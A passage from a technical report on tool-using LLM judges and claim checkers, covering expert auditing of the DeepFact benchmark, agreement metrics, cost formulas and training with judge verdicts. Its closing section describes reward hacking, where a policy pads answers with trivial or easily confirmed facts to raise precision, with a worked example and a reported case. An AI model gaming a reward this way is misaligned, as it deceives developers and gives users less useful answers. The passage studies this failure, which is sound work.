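B_t is the current set of labels and reasons, ΔB_t contains the accepted changes, and ⊕ means that the new entries replace the old ones. Suppose a challenger disagrees with 20 of 100 labels and the auditor accepts 12 of its challenges. Those 12 labels change, and the challenger's score rises from 80% to 92%.

The same experts worked alone in the first of the study's four rounds and acted as auditors in the other three. The first challenger was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent that can hand searches to a second agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval.

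| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 87 of 143 (60.8%) |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 115 of 143 (80.4%) |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 122 of 143 (85.3%) |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 130 of 143 (90.9%) |

The last gain, from round 2 to round 3, is small but probably not due to the choice of reports. When the team resampled the 15 reports, the 95% interval for this gain was 1.4 to 7.9 points.

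Experts can also audit only some of the disagreements and keep most of the benefit. In a simulation that replayed the experts' decisions, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round led to a final accuracy of 89.5%, and auditing one quarter led to 76.2%.

### Did the experts weigh the evidence or defer?

An agent can argue persuasively for a wrong verdict, and a tired expert may accept it. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by not telling the experts how good each agent was and by warning them that both the agents' verdicts and the experts' own earlier labels contained errors. They also tracked what happened to each hidden claim. The table shows the first round of auditing, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

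| Expert's first label | Agent's label | Claims | Expert correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 80% of the agent's good corrections and resisted 83% of its bad ones. They got 115 claims right, compared with 104 for the agent alone, so the experts and the agent did better together than either did alone.

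This is good evidence against blind deference, but it covers only the first challenger. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes and may defend them more convincingly, so the 83% figure might not hold in later rounds.

The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the procedure. When the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is no dispute to audit, so the error stays in the benchmark until a later challenger disagrees with it.

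Some of the improvement may also come from the experts reading a difficult claim twice. To measure this, a second group of experts could reread the same disputed claims without the agent's evidence.

Huang and colleagues also let agents audit one another. The auditor did better than the audited agent had done alone, and it mattered little whether the auditor was the stronger or the weaker agent. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. If so, a developer who wants better labels should first look for a checker that finds new evidence.

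### What the hidden claims can show

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most of the hidden claims were unsupported. Someone who marked every hidden claim "unsupported" would get 120 of 143 right, or 84%, which is better than the experts did either alone or after the first audit.

The 60.8% is therefore a poor guide to how experts would do on an ordinary report. Experts who accepted 95% of sound claims and caught 54% of false ones would score about 61% on the hidden set, but 84% on the benchmark's natural claims, of which only 27% were unsupported. Experts who rejected too many sound claims could also score 61% on the hidden set and do no better on the natural ones.

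The same mix could make the experts look more accurate in the later rounds than they were. If reading the agents' arguments made them more suspicious of every claim, their accuracy on the hidden claims would rise even if they also began to reject sound ones.

The totals show that the experts became much better at catching planted errors. Even if all 87 of their initial correct answers were on altered sentences, they caught only 73% of the errors. After the last round they had made only 13 mistakes, so they caught at least 89%. It is possible, though unlikely, that all 13 mistakes were on the 23 supported claims, which would mean that the experts wrongly rejected more than half of those claims.

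Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The team responds that it based the planted errors on real failures, and that the natural errors in the test set fall into the same three groups. In one natural error, a report said that positive emotions such as hope went with greater engagement in language learning, while anxiety reduced participation. The expert checked the study and found that it had measured emotions as a whole, without separating positive from negative. Finding an error like that takes the same sort of work as finding a planted one.

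There may still be differences in difficulty. In two of the three printed examples of planted errors, the altered sentence lacks the web link that followed the original. If the experts saw the sentences in that form, they lost the quickest way to check them. After the study, the experts reviewed the hidden claims and confirmed 99.3% of the labels. This supports the labels but doesn't show that the errors were typical.

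A benchmark that changes in response to its challengers may also come to favour similar checkers, as noted earlier for DeepFact-Eval. SmolAgents is a different system, but it too used an OpenAI model, so all three challengers may have missed the same sources. Huang and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- They keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims, whose labels don't depend on any agent.
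- Experts re-audit the benchmark once accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts.
- Every published score names the version of the benchmark, so that nobody compares scores from different versions by mistake.

They also tested a stricter rule that changes a label only if both a human and an agent auditor accept the challenge. This rule raised accuracy on the hidden claims from about 86% to 88% in round 2 but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3, so it blocked some correct changes as well as incorrect ones.

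About a month after the study, the experts labelled the other claims again, with all the agents' evidence in view, and gave the same label as before 92.7% of the time. Their judgments were stable, but people who reread the same evidence may well repeat the same mistake. A stronger test would be to use a challenger with a different company's model and a different search engine, and count how many labels the experts then changed.

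### Agreement about overall quality

There is no known correct answer to which of two reports is more insightful, so the usual standard for judging overall quality is how well experts agree with one another. DeepResearch Bench (2025) reports that its RACE judge matched experts' preferences on about 71% of pairs of reports, while the experts matched one another on about 68%.

This doesn't mean that the judge was better than an expert, because a panel's combined opinion is less erratic than one person's and therefore easier to match. Suppose each of three experts independently agrees with the general view of the field on 80% of pairs. Two of them will agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three will match the general view about 90% of the time, and a judge exactly as good as one expert will agree with that majority 74% of the time, which is more often than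 the experts agree with each other.

Huang, Yan and colleagues compared DRBench Pro's scores with the average ratings of three experts. The correlations were 0.83 for overall quality, 0.78 for breadth and 0.81 for depth. These figures measure agreement with the panel's average, so they cannot show whether the benchmark could replace an individual expert.

Judges do better on narrow criteria. DRBench Pro compared three judges with human-reviewed labels for 3,695 rubric decisions in 12 reports. It measured agreement by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives each label equal weight, however common it is.

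| Judge | Covered or not covered | Satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

All three scored lower when they had to distinguish partial coverage from full or no coverage. Whether a report counts as "partly satisfied" is a matter of degree, so a judge and a person can more easily disagree.

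In the *DeepFact* pilot, a second annotator whose field differed slightly from the report's subject often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Experts should therefore record their verdicts separately before comparing them.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

When one label is much more common than the other, two raters will often agree by chance. Suppose an expert and a judge each label 100 claims from a careful report:

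| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: supported | 87 | 3 |
| Expert: unsupported | 8 | 2 |

The judge agrees with the expert on 89 of 100 claims. A program that answered "supported" every time would agree on 90, because the expert considered ten claims unsupported. The judge found only two of those ten.

Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

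κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.89, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters used each label as often as they did but at random. The expert chose "supported" 90% of the time and the judge 95%, so

p_e = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

This gives κ = 0.03 / 0.14, or about 0.21. The program that always answers "supported" gets a κ of 0, despite its higher agreement.

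Wu and colleagues had people review the verdicts of their search-based claim checker. The reviewers endorsed most of the verdicts, but the labels were unbalanced, so the high endorsement rate alone is weak evidence of how well the checker finds false claims.

Raw agreement is an adequate measure for balanced pairs of answers, where chance agreement is 50%. Findeis and colleagues chose it because it is easier to interpret and matches the measure used by RewardBench. The annotators' 76.83% agreement in their test corresponds to a κ of about 0.54.

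κ has a drawback of its own, which is that it depends on the mix of labels. A judge that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones has a κ of 0.70 when half the claims are false, but only about 0.53 when a tenth are. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases. Testers should therefore also report the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims wrongly flagged, which a reader can apply to any mix.

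### Dividing the work

People are still better at deciding whether a sentence contains a claim to check. One sentence in the ExpertQA benchmark advises a user to narrow a question by time period or place. DeepFact-Eval marked it as supported because research guides give similar advice, but a human reviewer pointed out that it makes no factual claim. The reviewer found 14 such cases among DeepFact-Eval's 90 disagreements with ExpertQA.

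People also do well at choosing between two sets of evidence in a field they know. They do less well at finding the evidence and staying attentive through hundreds of claims. In the *DeepFact* pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then did worse. Their expertise was also narrower than expected, as a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and less accurate on a report about language models that use retrieval.

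For a report with 300 claims, a sensible division might work like this:

1. A person marks the claims on which the conclusions depend and lists what the report should cover.
2. The judge checks all 300 claims and saves the passage behind each verdict.
3. An expert labels the most important claims before seeing the judge's verdicts, then audits the disagreements.
4. The expert reviews the judge's other flags, along with a random sample of the claims it accepted.

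In the *DeepFact* study, the experts committed to an answer before they saw the agent's evidence. This order matters because they might have resisted the agent's mistakes less often if they had seen its verdict first. Labelling without the agent's help is the slowest part of the work, so it makes sense to reserve it for the most important claims.

The expert needs the random sample because the judge does not flag the errors it misses. If the expert checks 30 accepted claims and finds no errors, the error rate among the rest could still be as high as about 10%. Finding none in 100 would lower that limit to about 3%.

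The judge can help assess depth, emphasis and usefulness by pointing out missing topics and comparing drafts, but people who know the intended reader should make the final decision. When experts disagree about which report is better, the benchmark should keep their separate verdicts, because a single label would penalize the judge for agreeing with some of the experts.

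## What a judgment costs in money and time

Checking all 300 claims in a report may cost too much to be practical. The cost depends mostly on how many claims the judge checks and how much text it reads for each one.

### A cost formula

A tool-using judge pays for its searches and for the text its model reads and writes. Model providers charge by the token, with a higher price for output (text written) than for input (text read). Judging one response costs roughly

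C = n · (q · p_s + t_in · p_in + t_out · p_out) + V.

Here n is the number of claims, q is the number of searches per claim, and p_s is the price of a search. For each claim, the model reads t_in tokens at price p_in and writes t_out tokens at price p_out. V is the cost of the final verdict.

On 23 December 2025, OpenAI listed GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, according to Huang and colleagues in *DeepFact*. Search prices depend on the provider, so suppose that a search costs half a cent. A checker that reads only search snippets might make three searches per claim, read 4,000 tokens and write 500. One claim then costs

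3 × $0.005 + 4,000 × $0.000002 + 500 × $0.000008 = $0.027.

A 600-token answer might contain 20 such claims. Checking them costs $0.54, and the final verdict adds about a cent. For a report with 200 claims, the checks cost $5.40 and the verdict about five cents.

DeepFact-Eval, which examines whole documents, costs far more. With GPT-4.1, its tokens cost $1.16 per sentence. It can keep up to 40 sources and make two rounds of five searches, which add at most another $0.05 at half a cent each. The table counts one sentence as one claim.

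| Judge | 600-token answer, 20 claims | Report, 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, one reading without tools | $0.006 | $0.025 |
| Claim checker that reads snippets | $0.55 | $5.45 |
| DeepFact-Eval | $24 | $242 |

The figures in the first row are based on an assumed 1,000 input tokens for the answer and 10,500 for the report, including instructions, and 500 output tokens for each judgment. Comparing two responses would roughly double the figures for the claim checkers, because they would have to check both.

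Reading accounts for about seven eighths of DeepFact-Eval's token cost. The system read about 517,000 tokens for each sentence it checked and wrote fewer than 19,000. The true amount of reading is probably larger, because a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, summarizes the documents, and the team converted its use into the equivalent cost of GPT-4.1. So the best way to make such a checker cheaper is to have it read less.

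Costs can also rise faster than the number of claims. If a checker rereads a 10,000-token report for each of its 200 claims, it reads two million tokens, which cost $4. A report twice as long with twice as many claims would require eight million tokens and cost $16. A checker can avoid most of this cost by summarizing the context briefly once and reusing the summary for every claim.

### Why delay follows different rules

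The judge has to pay for every claim, but it doesn't have to check them one after another. Checks of different claims can run at the same time. Successive searches on one claim cannot, because the judge needs the first results to decide what to search for next. If a judge checks m claims at once and each takes r rounds of τ seconds, the delay is about

T = ⌈n / m⌉ · r · τ + T_0,

where ⌈n / m⌉ is the number of batches, rounded up, and T_0 is the time needed to split the response into claims and write the verdict.

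Suppose each round takes 20 seconds and each claim needs two rounds. Checking 200 claims one after another would take 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours. For the same cost, checking 50 at a time would take 160 seconds, and checking all 200 at once would take 40.

The agent framework that Huang, Yan and colleagues built for *DRBench Pro* has a similar structure. It splits a research question into three parts and investigates them in parallel, with up to seven rounds of model calls for each. It then looks for gaps and may investigate a fourth part. If planning, the gap check and the final writing each count as one round, the longest chain has 17 rounds, compared with 31 if the first three parts ran one after another. The framework writes reports and does not judge them, but a judge could arrange its checks the same way.

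Checking claims in parallel still takes as long as the slowest check. If each claim has a 1% chance of getting stuck on a slow web page, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of being delayed, and a report with 200 claims has an 87% chance. A time limit for each claim prevents this but leaves a few more claims labeled inconclusive.

You et al. point out that costs compound when later checks depend on earlier results. They add that the delay limits the use of these judges for live content moderation and for reinforcement learning, where the policy can't be updated until the verdicts arrive.

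### What developers have paid

Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than crowd workers. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used an older model and claims that are easier to check than those in research reports.

The costs in *DeepFact* are more useful for research reports. The table shows costs for checkers that ran on GPT-4.1, at December 2025 prices. These cover model use but apparently not search fees.

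| Checker | Cost per sentence | Cost for 200 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, one sentence at a time | $1.16 | $232 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | $0.30 | $60 | 77.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | $0.21 | $42 | 76.3% |
| SmolAgents | $0.62 | $124 | 68.8% |
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | $36 | 69.1% |
| GPT-Researcher, deeper search | $0.28 | $56 | 68.3% |

The grouped versions, called DeepFact-Eval-lite, check related sentences together. Checking sentences in groups of ten cost only slightly more than GPT-Researcher and was seven points more accurate. Letting GPT-Researcher search more deeply raised its cost by over half without improving its accuracy.

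Expert time costs more than any of these checkers. Building DeepFact-Bench took over 400 hours, and the outside experts earned about $30 an hour. If all the hours cost that much, the 944 sentences cost at least $12,000, or about $13 and 25 minutes each. These figures include the later rounds, in which experts audited the checkers' challenges. In the first of those rounds, auditing a sentence took about 55% as long as labeling it from scratch, and in the last two it took about 30% as long.

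For 200 sentences, the full version of DeepFact-Eval costs $190 more than using groups of ten and labels about 14 more sentences correctly. Each extra correct label therefore costs roughly $13, about the cost of having an expert label one sentence. That may be worth paying for a report that will guide an important decision, but it is hard to justify for a routine comparison of two models.

*DRBench Pro* shows what it costs to run a benchmark without fact-checking. Huang, Yan and colleagues recorded these costs for 16 agents on 144 research questions in 2026:

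| Stage | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test with Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,610.61 | $11.18 per question |
| Generating 2,304 reports | $1,069.27 | $0.46 per report |
| Judging them with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $629.11 | $0.27 per report |

About 80% of the construction cost went to the graphs of linked Wikipedia articles. The team built graphs for 240 topics and kept 48, so it probably spent about $8,000 on construction in all. Generating a report cost between about one cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $2.13 with o3 Deep Research.

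The judge marked an average of 306 criteria per report, so each decision cost less than a tenth of a cent. The cost was this low because the judge had no tools and only looked for stated facts in the report. Using DeepFact-Eval to check 200 sentences in every report would cost about $535,000, or $97,000 if it checked them in groups of ten. Checking a single report one sentence at a time would cost over 100 times as much as having the most expensive agent write one.

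### Whether a more expensive model judges better

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several LLM judges on cost and agreement with people. The benchmark tests how well models answer questions about long PDF documents. For each question, one judge checks whether the model stated the right facts from the document, and another checks whether its final answer is correct. Both judges get the reference answers or facts, so they don't have to search.

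The table gives the cost per 1,000 questions and Cohen's κ with human labels.

| Judge | Facts, cost | Facts, κ | Final answers, cost | Final answers, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.83 | 0.775 | $0.05 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $2.09 | 0.880 | $0.91 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.4 | $16.10 | 0.768 | $1.49 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $31.50 | 0.779 | $4.11 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.5 | $32.10 | 0.791 | $3.80 | 0.933 |

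Qwen3.6-Plus agreed most closely with people on both tasks, although GPT-5.5 cost 15 times as much for judging facts. The differences on final answers are too small to matter much, since the best and worst judges were only about two cases apart out of 150.

The more expensive model did judge better on a visual task, deciding whether a model had marked the right part of a page. GPT-5.5 reached a κ of 0.821, compared with 0.791 for Qwen3.6-Plus, but GPT-5.5 again cost about 15 times as much. A developer therefore can't choose a judge by price alone. Having people label 150 or 200 cases and testing several models on them costs little compared with using the wrong judge thousands of times.

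These judges already had the evidence, so a developer should still test tool-using judges on the whole task, including the search.

### Grouping claims and reusing evidence

A checker that verifies sentences in groups can find and read a study once for all the sentences that discuss it. Grouping cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by about 82% this way. The additional savings shrink as groups grow, because each sentence still needs some evidence of its own. Moving from single sentences to groups of five saved $0.86 per sentence, and moving from five to ten saved only another $0.09.

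Checking sentences in groups of ten saves money but lowered overall accuracy by seven points, mainly because the checker missed more unsupported sentences. The share it caught, calculated from the published precision and recall as before, fell from 76–79% for single sentences to 61–65% with groups of five and 55–60% with groups of ten. The share of supported sentences it wrongly flagged hardly changed, at 11.8% for single sentences and 11.0% for groups of ten. If the limit of ten searches applies to a whole group, ten sentences get an average of at most one search each, which might explain the loss.

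Judging several facts in one prompt can reduce accuracy even when the judge does not search. In *DocScope*, doing this with Qwen3.6-Plus cut the cost by 28% but lowered its agreement with people (κ) from 0.880 to 0.827. Feng and colleagues suspect that items in the same prompt interfere with one another. They still used the cheaper version for their main results because it agreed with people better than any other model they had tested on that task.

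A judge can also save its evidence and reuse it for later responses. Suppose eight answers to the same question make 20 claims each, but only 70 of the 160 claims are distinct. Checking each distinct claim once would cut checks by 56%. Each claim would also get the same label in every answer, which makes the comparison fairer.

Researchers can reuse whole verdicts when they vary only one part of a system. Findeis and colleagues did this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* because the tool-use steps took most of the computing time.

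If the judge misreads saved evidence, the mistake affects every answer that makes the same claim. Saved facts also go out of date, as they do in a frozen index, so the judge should look up changing figures, such as share prices, daily.

### Checking a sample

Checking 20 of a report's 200 claims costs a tenth as much as checking them all. Suppose four of the 200 are wrong and the judge picks its 20 at random. The chance that it picks none of the four is

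(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.654.

The sample covers 10% of the claims but has only a 34.6% chance of including an error. If the checker recognizes 80% of the errors it examines, the chance of finding one falls to about 28.5%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the sample would need 105 claims.

Random samples are much better for measuring a system's average error rate. If a tester checks 20 claims in each of 100 reports, the sample has 2,000 claims. If the true error rate is 2%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of that rate, provided that errors don't cluster in a few reports. At DeepFact-Eval's price, this would cost $2,320 instead of $23,200.

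A judge looking for errors in one report should choose its sample of claims deliberately. For DeepFact-Bench, Huang and colleagues set quotas by how important the claims were. In one example, 40% of the sample goes to claims the main conclusion depends on, 35% to claims that directly support those, 20% to ordinary supporting claims and 5% to background. Within each group, they favoured claims that an automatic checker had doubted.

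Such a screen can make the judge much more likely to check a false claim. Suppose it marks 40 of the 200 claims as doubtful, including three of the four errors, and the judge draws all 20 of the claims it checks at random from those 40. The chance that the sample includes at least one error rises from 34.6% to 88.5%. But the sample will never include the fourth error, and its error rate will on average be far higher than the report's.

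The screen also has to be cheap. Huang and colleagues screened with SmolAgents, which would cost $124 for 200 sentences, while checking 20 of them with DeepFact-Eval costs $23. They wanted to save expert time, which costs much more. A developer who wants to save on automatic checking could screen with an ordinary LLM judge instead.

### Using tools only on doubtful cases

A developer can run an ordinary LLM judge on every response and call the tool-using judge only when the first is unsure. If the ordinary judge costs c_0, the tool-using judge costs c_1 and a share d of cases is doubtful, the average cost is

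c_0 + d · c_1.

At the prices above for the 600-token answer, and with 30% of cases doubtful, this costs $0.006 + 0.3 × $0.55 = $0.171, which is 69% less than $0.55.

If the ordinary judge passes along only the cases it is unsure about, its confident mistakes go unchecked by the tools. If it passes 30% of cases to a tool-using judge that is right 90% of the time on all kinds of cases, and is itself right on 85% of the rest, the combination is right in 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 85 = 86.5% of cases. The developer gives up 3.5 points of accuracy in exchange for the savings from using the tools on fewer cases.

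Some judgments don't need a model. *DocScope* does not call its visual judge when a model's answer contains no valid region on the page, because the region must then be wrong. It also tested simple geometric formulas for how much two regions overlap. These formulas cost almost nothing, and they agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 did and about as well as Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus did better than the formulas, so a model was worth paying for only if it was one of the better ones.

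You et al. recommend adding more levels, so that easy cases get a light check, harder ones are split into parts, and cases with weak evidence go to more tools or to a person. Each level adds a decision that can go wrong. A developer can test these decisions by sending a random sample of the easy cases through the full procedure.

### A smaller judge

A smaller model costs less per input token, which matters when input makes up most of the bill. Without special training, though, it may make many more mistakes. When DeepFact-Eval ran on Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 83.4% on GPT-4.1. It wrongly flagged 23.4% of supported sentences, about twice the rate on GPT-4.1. It was still more accurate than any of the other checkers that Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1, so its procedure made up for much of the smaller model's weakness.

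Training may recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for TIR-Judge on questions that code can check. But a small judge of long factual answers would still have to search, and training does not make searches cheaper.

Training also has a fixed cost F for labels, computing and testing. If the small judge saves s dollars per judgment, it recovers this cost after F / s judgments. With a fixed cost of $30,000 and a saving of $0.15 per judgment, that is 200,000 judgments. A benchmark with 2,304 reports is too small for the savings to cover the cost, but a developer who uses the judge to train another model could recover it within days.

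### Why training costs more than benchmarking

In a benchmark, the judge assesses each system's responses once. When developers train a policy on a judge's verdicts, the policy writes new responses at every step, and the judge has to assess all of them. If each step uses 512 prompts with eight responses to each, the judge makes 4,096 judgments per step and 2,048,000 over 500 steps.

At an illustrative $0.20 per judgment, one step costs about $819 and the whole run about $410,000. Judging all 2,304 reports in *DRBench Pro* at that price would cost $461. Twenty cents is a modest budget, since it would cover only about seven claims with the snippet checker in the first example.

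| Judge | Cost per judgment | One step | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge on a 600-token answer | $0.006 | $25 | $12,000 |
| Illustrative tool-using judge | $0.20 | $819 | $410,000 |
| Snippet checker on a 600-token answer | $0.55 | $2,250 | $1.1 million |
| DeepFact-Eval on a report with 200 claims | $242 | $991,000 | $496 million |

A developer might consider using the snippet checker on every claim in short answers, but nobody could afford to run DeepFact-Eval on every claim in full reports. Training on reports would require a much cheaper check, such as checking a small sample of claims from each report. In the sampling example, most samples of 20 claims would miss all the errors in a fairly accurate report, so the policy would often get the same reward for a report with four errors as for one with none.

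The number of searches can be as much of an obstacle as their price. With 20 claims per answer and three searches per claim, one step needs 245,760 searches. If the search service allows 100 per second, the searches alone take about 41 minutes per step, or two weeks over 500 steps. The computers that train the policy may sit idle for much of that time, which adds to the cost.

Saved evidence helps more in training than in most benchmarks because training usually repeats prompts. If the training set has 25,600 prompts, each comes up ten times in 500 steps. The responses will differ each time, but many of their claims will be the same, so the judge can look up a fact once and reuse it. The judge will still need new searches for claims the policy has not made before, which may include new mistakes.

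## Selecting and training models with the verdicts

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to pick the best of several responses, to choose pairs of responses for training, or to reward a policy while it learns. The judge's mistakes do more harm in each use than in the one before. When the judge picks a response, a mistake spoils one answer without changing the model. When a developer trains on a fixed set of verdicts, the model learns from the mistakes too. When the verdicts serve as live rewards, the policy keeps generating new responses and repeats whatever scores well, so it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

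### Picking the best of several responses

When its verdicts are used to select or train models, the judge needs to rank responses accurately, especially the best ones. Scoring every response two points too high does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

Suppose that quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Picking the top-scoring of four drafts then gives an answer about 0.5 standard deviations better than average, and picking from 16 gives about 0.9. But a larger set is also more likely to contain a draft that the judge wrongly scores highest. If one draft in 100 has a feature that wrongly earns it the top score, the chance of including such a draft rises from 4% with four drafts to 47% with 64.

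OpenReward compares two answers at a time, so it would need a knockout tournament of seven comparisons to choose among eight. Hu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several responses each. OpenReward picked the labelled winner 75.18% of the time, compared with 68.87% for RM-R1. If those rates held in all three rounds, the best answer would win about 42% of the time with OpenReward and 33% with RM-R1. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than accuracy.

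Judges trained on pairs of responses may also fail when given more than two. In Long-form RewardBench, Huang and colleagues asked three such judges to choose the best of four responses. One judge gave no valid choice in 7.9% of its replies, another in 23.3% and the third in 68.8%.

### Filtering preference pairs

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, each with a chosen and a rejected one. Its loss resembles the pairwise loss for scalar reward models, but it replaces the scores with changes in the policy's own probabilities:

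L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_c) / π₀(y_c)] − β · log[π(y_r) / π₀(y_r)] ).

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. π is a response's probability under the policy, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a fixed weight. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

The judge needs a low rate of wrong labels. If a random share ε of the labels is wrong, their gradients partly cancel those from the correct labels, leaving the average gradient at the start of training at 1 − 2ε of its full strength. This fraction is about 0.50 at OpenReward's accuracy on UltraFeedback and 0.38 at RM-R1's. More data can make up for random mistakes but not for consistent ones, such as a preference for short answers, because the policy learns those as if they were part of the task.

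Hu and colleagues trained two Qwen-2.5 models by DPO on UltraFeedback pairs selected by OpenReward or RM-R1. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Judge that selected the pairs | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 39.04% | 48.55% | 50.19% | 45.93% |
| RM-R1 | 41.00% | 48.81% | 51.53% | 47.11% |
| OpenReward | 43.33% | 50.63% | 50.12% | 48.03% |

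OpenReward's pairs raised the average by 2.1 points, 0.9 more than RM-R1's. On TriviaQA, OpenReward's pairs brought no improvement, while RM-R1's added 1.3 points. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.56% to 39.03% with OpenReward and to 37.99% with RM-R1. The differences between the two judges are small enough that another training run might change them. Without a model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels for comparison, we also can't tell whether filtering with a judge helps at all.

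All three tests have short or multiple-choice answers, so they don't show whether either model writes better long answers.

Training on pairs chosen by a claim checker affects long answers more directly, but not always for the better. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each question, checked them with VeriScore, and paired answers that differed widely in precision. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they leave out doubtful statements, so the team used only pairs in which the two answers were within about 10% of each other in length. After DPO, the model's answers were more precise and slightly more detailed, but GPT-4o chose them over the starting model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

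Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar drawback when they repeated an earlier method, FLAME, which also ranks answers to factual questions by precision. They reproduced the factual gain on biographies, but FLAME's answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of ordinary training, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. They had to replace the original judge and reward models, which may explain part of the difference.

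### Rewards from live claim checking

In reinforcement learning, the judge also has to withstand a policy that is, in effect, searching for its errors. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, using VeriScore with live Google searches as part of the reward:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The main version uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it has no separate reward for detail.

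The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by extracting claims from all the sentences at once, running the searches in parallel and checking the claims in batches. The checking alone used 32 H100 GPUs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids live searches by preparing checklists and training reward models beforehand, which takes 20 hours. Computing the rewards then takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. However, the checklists can go out of date.

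The table shows Chen and colleagues' results, averaged over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation of its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
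| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Reinforcement learning raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, without making the answers less helpful on average. On the hardest set, Factory-Hard, precision rose the most, from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate for helpfulness was 47.1%.

The training and the final tests used different language models, which reduces the risk that the policy had learned to score well with only one model. Both still relied on VeriScore's method of counting claims, and no humans checked the results.

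### How a policy can exploit a claim checker

A policy can raise its precision without learning any facts. It can make fewer claims, add trivial ones, or stick to claims that are easy to confirm.

Suppose a user asks how the Suez Canal affected world trade, and the policy writes three answers. Answer A discusses trade in detail and gets some of it wrong. Answer B makes four safe statements about trade. Answer C makes five claims about trade, one of them unsupported, and adds 25 correct facts about the canal's length, ports and founder. Assume only A beats the reference answer. The last column uses the reward above with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

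| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Supported claims about trade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 75% | 15 | 0.81 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 | 0.80 |
| C | 29 of 30 | 97% | 4 | 0.94 |

If training moved the policy from A to C, precision would rise by 22 points while the user got 11 fewer useful facts. The relevance bonus is just enough to put A ahead of B, but μ would have to be more than 0.22 to put A ahead of C.

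Chen and colleagues got a response similar to Answer C in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, stated that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

One model that Amatya and colleagues trained is an extreme case of making fewer claims. It averaged only 0.6 claims per biography, yet had the highest precision of the six they compared. Its reward was designed for short questions and did not use a claim checker, but the result shows that precision can be misleading when an answer contains almost no claims.

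Easily confirmed claims have an advantage because checkers often reject true claims they can't find support for. Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels matched, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy can therefore gain by replacing a true but obscure fact with a well-known one. How easy a fact is to confirm also depends on the source. Wikipedia articles about the people in the biographies supported only about two fifths of the claims that a web search supported.

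### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues tested these remedies by training models with different combinations of the three terms.

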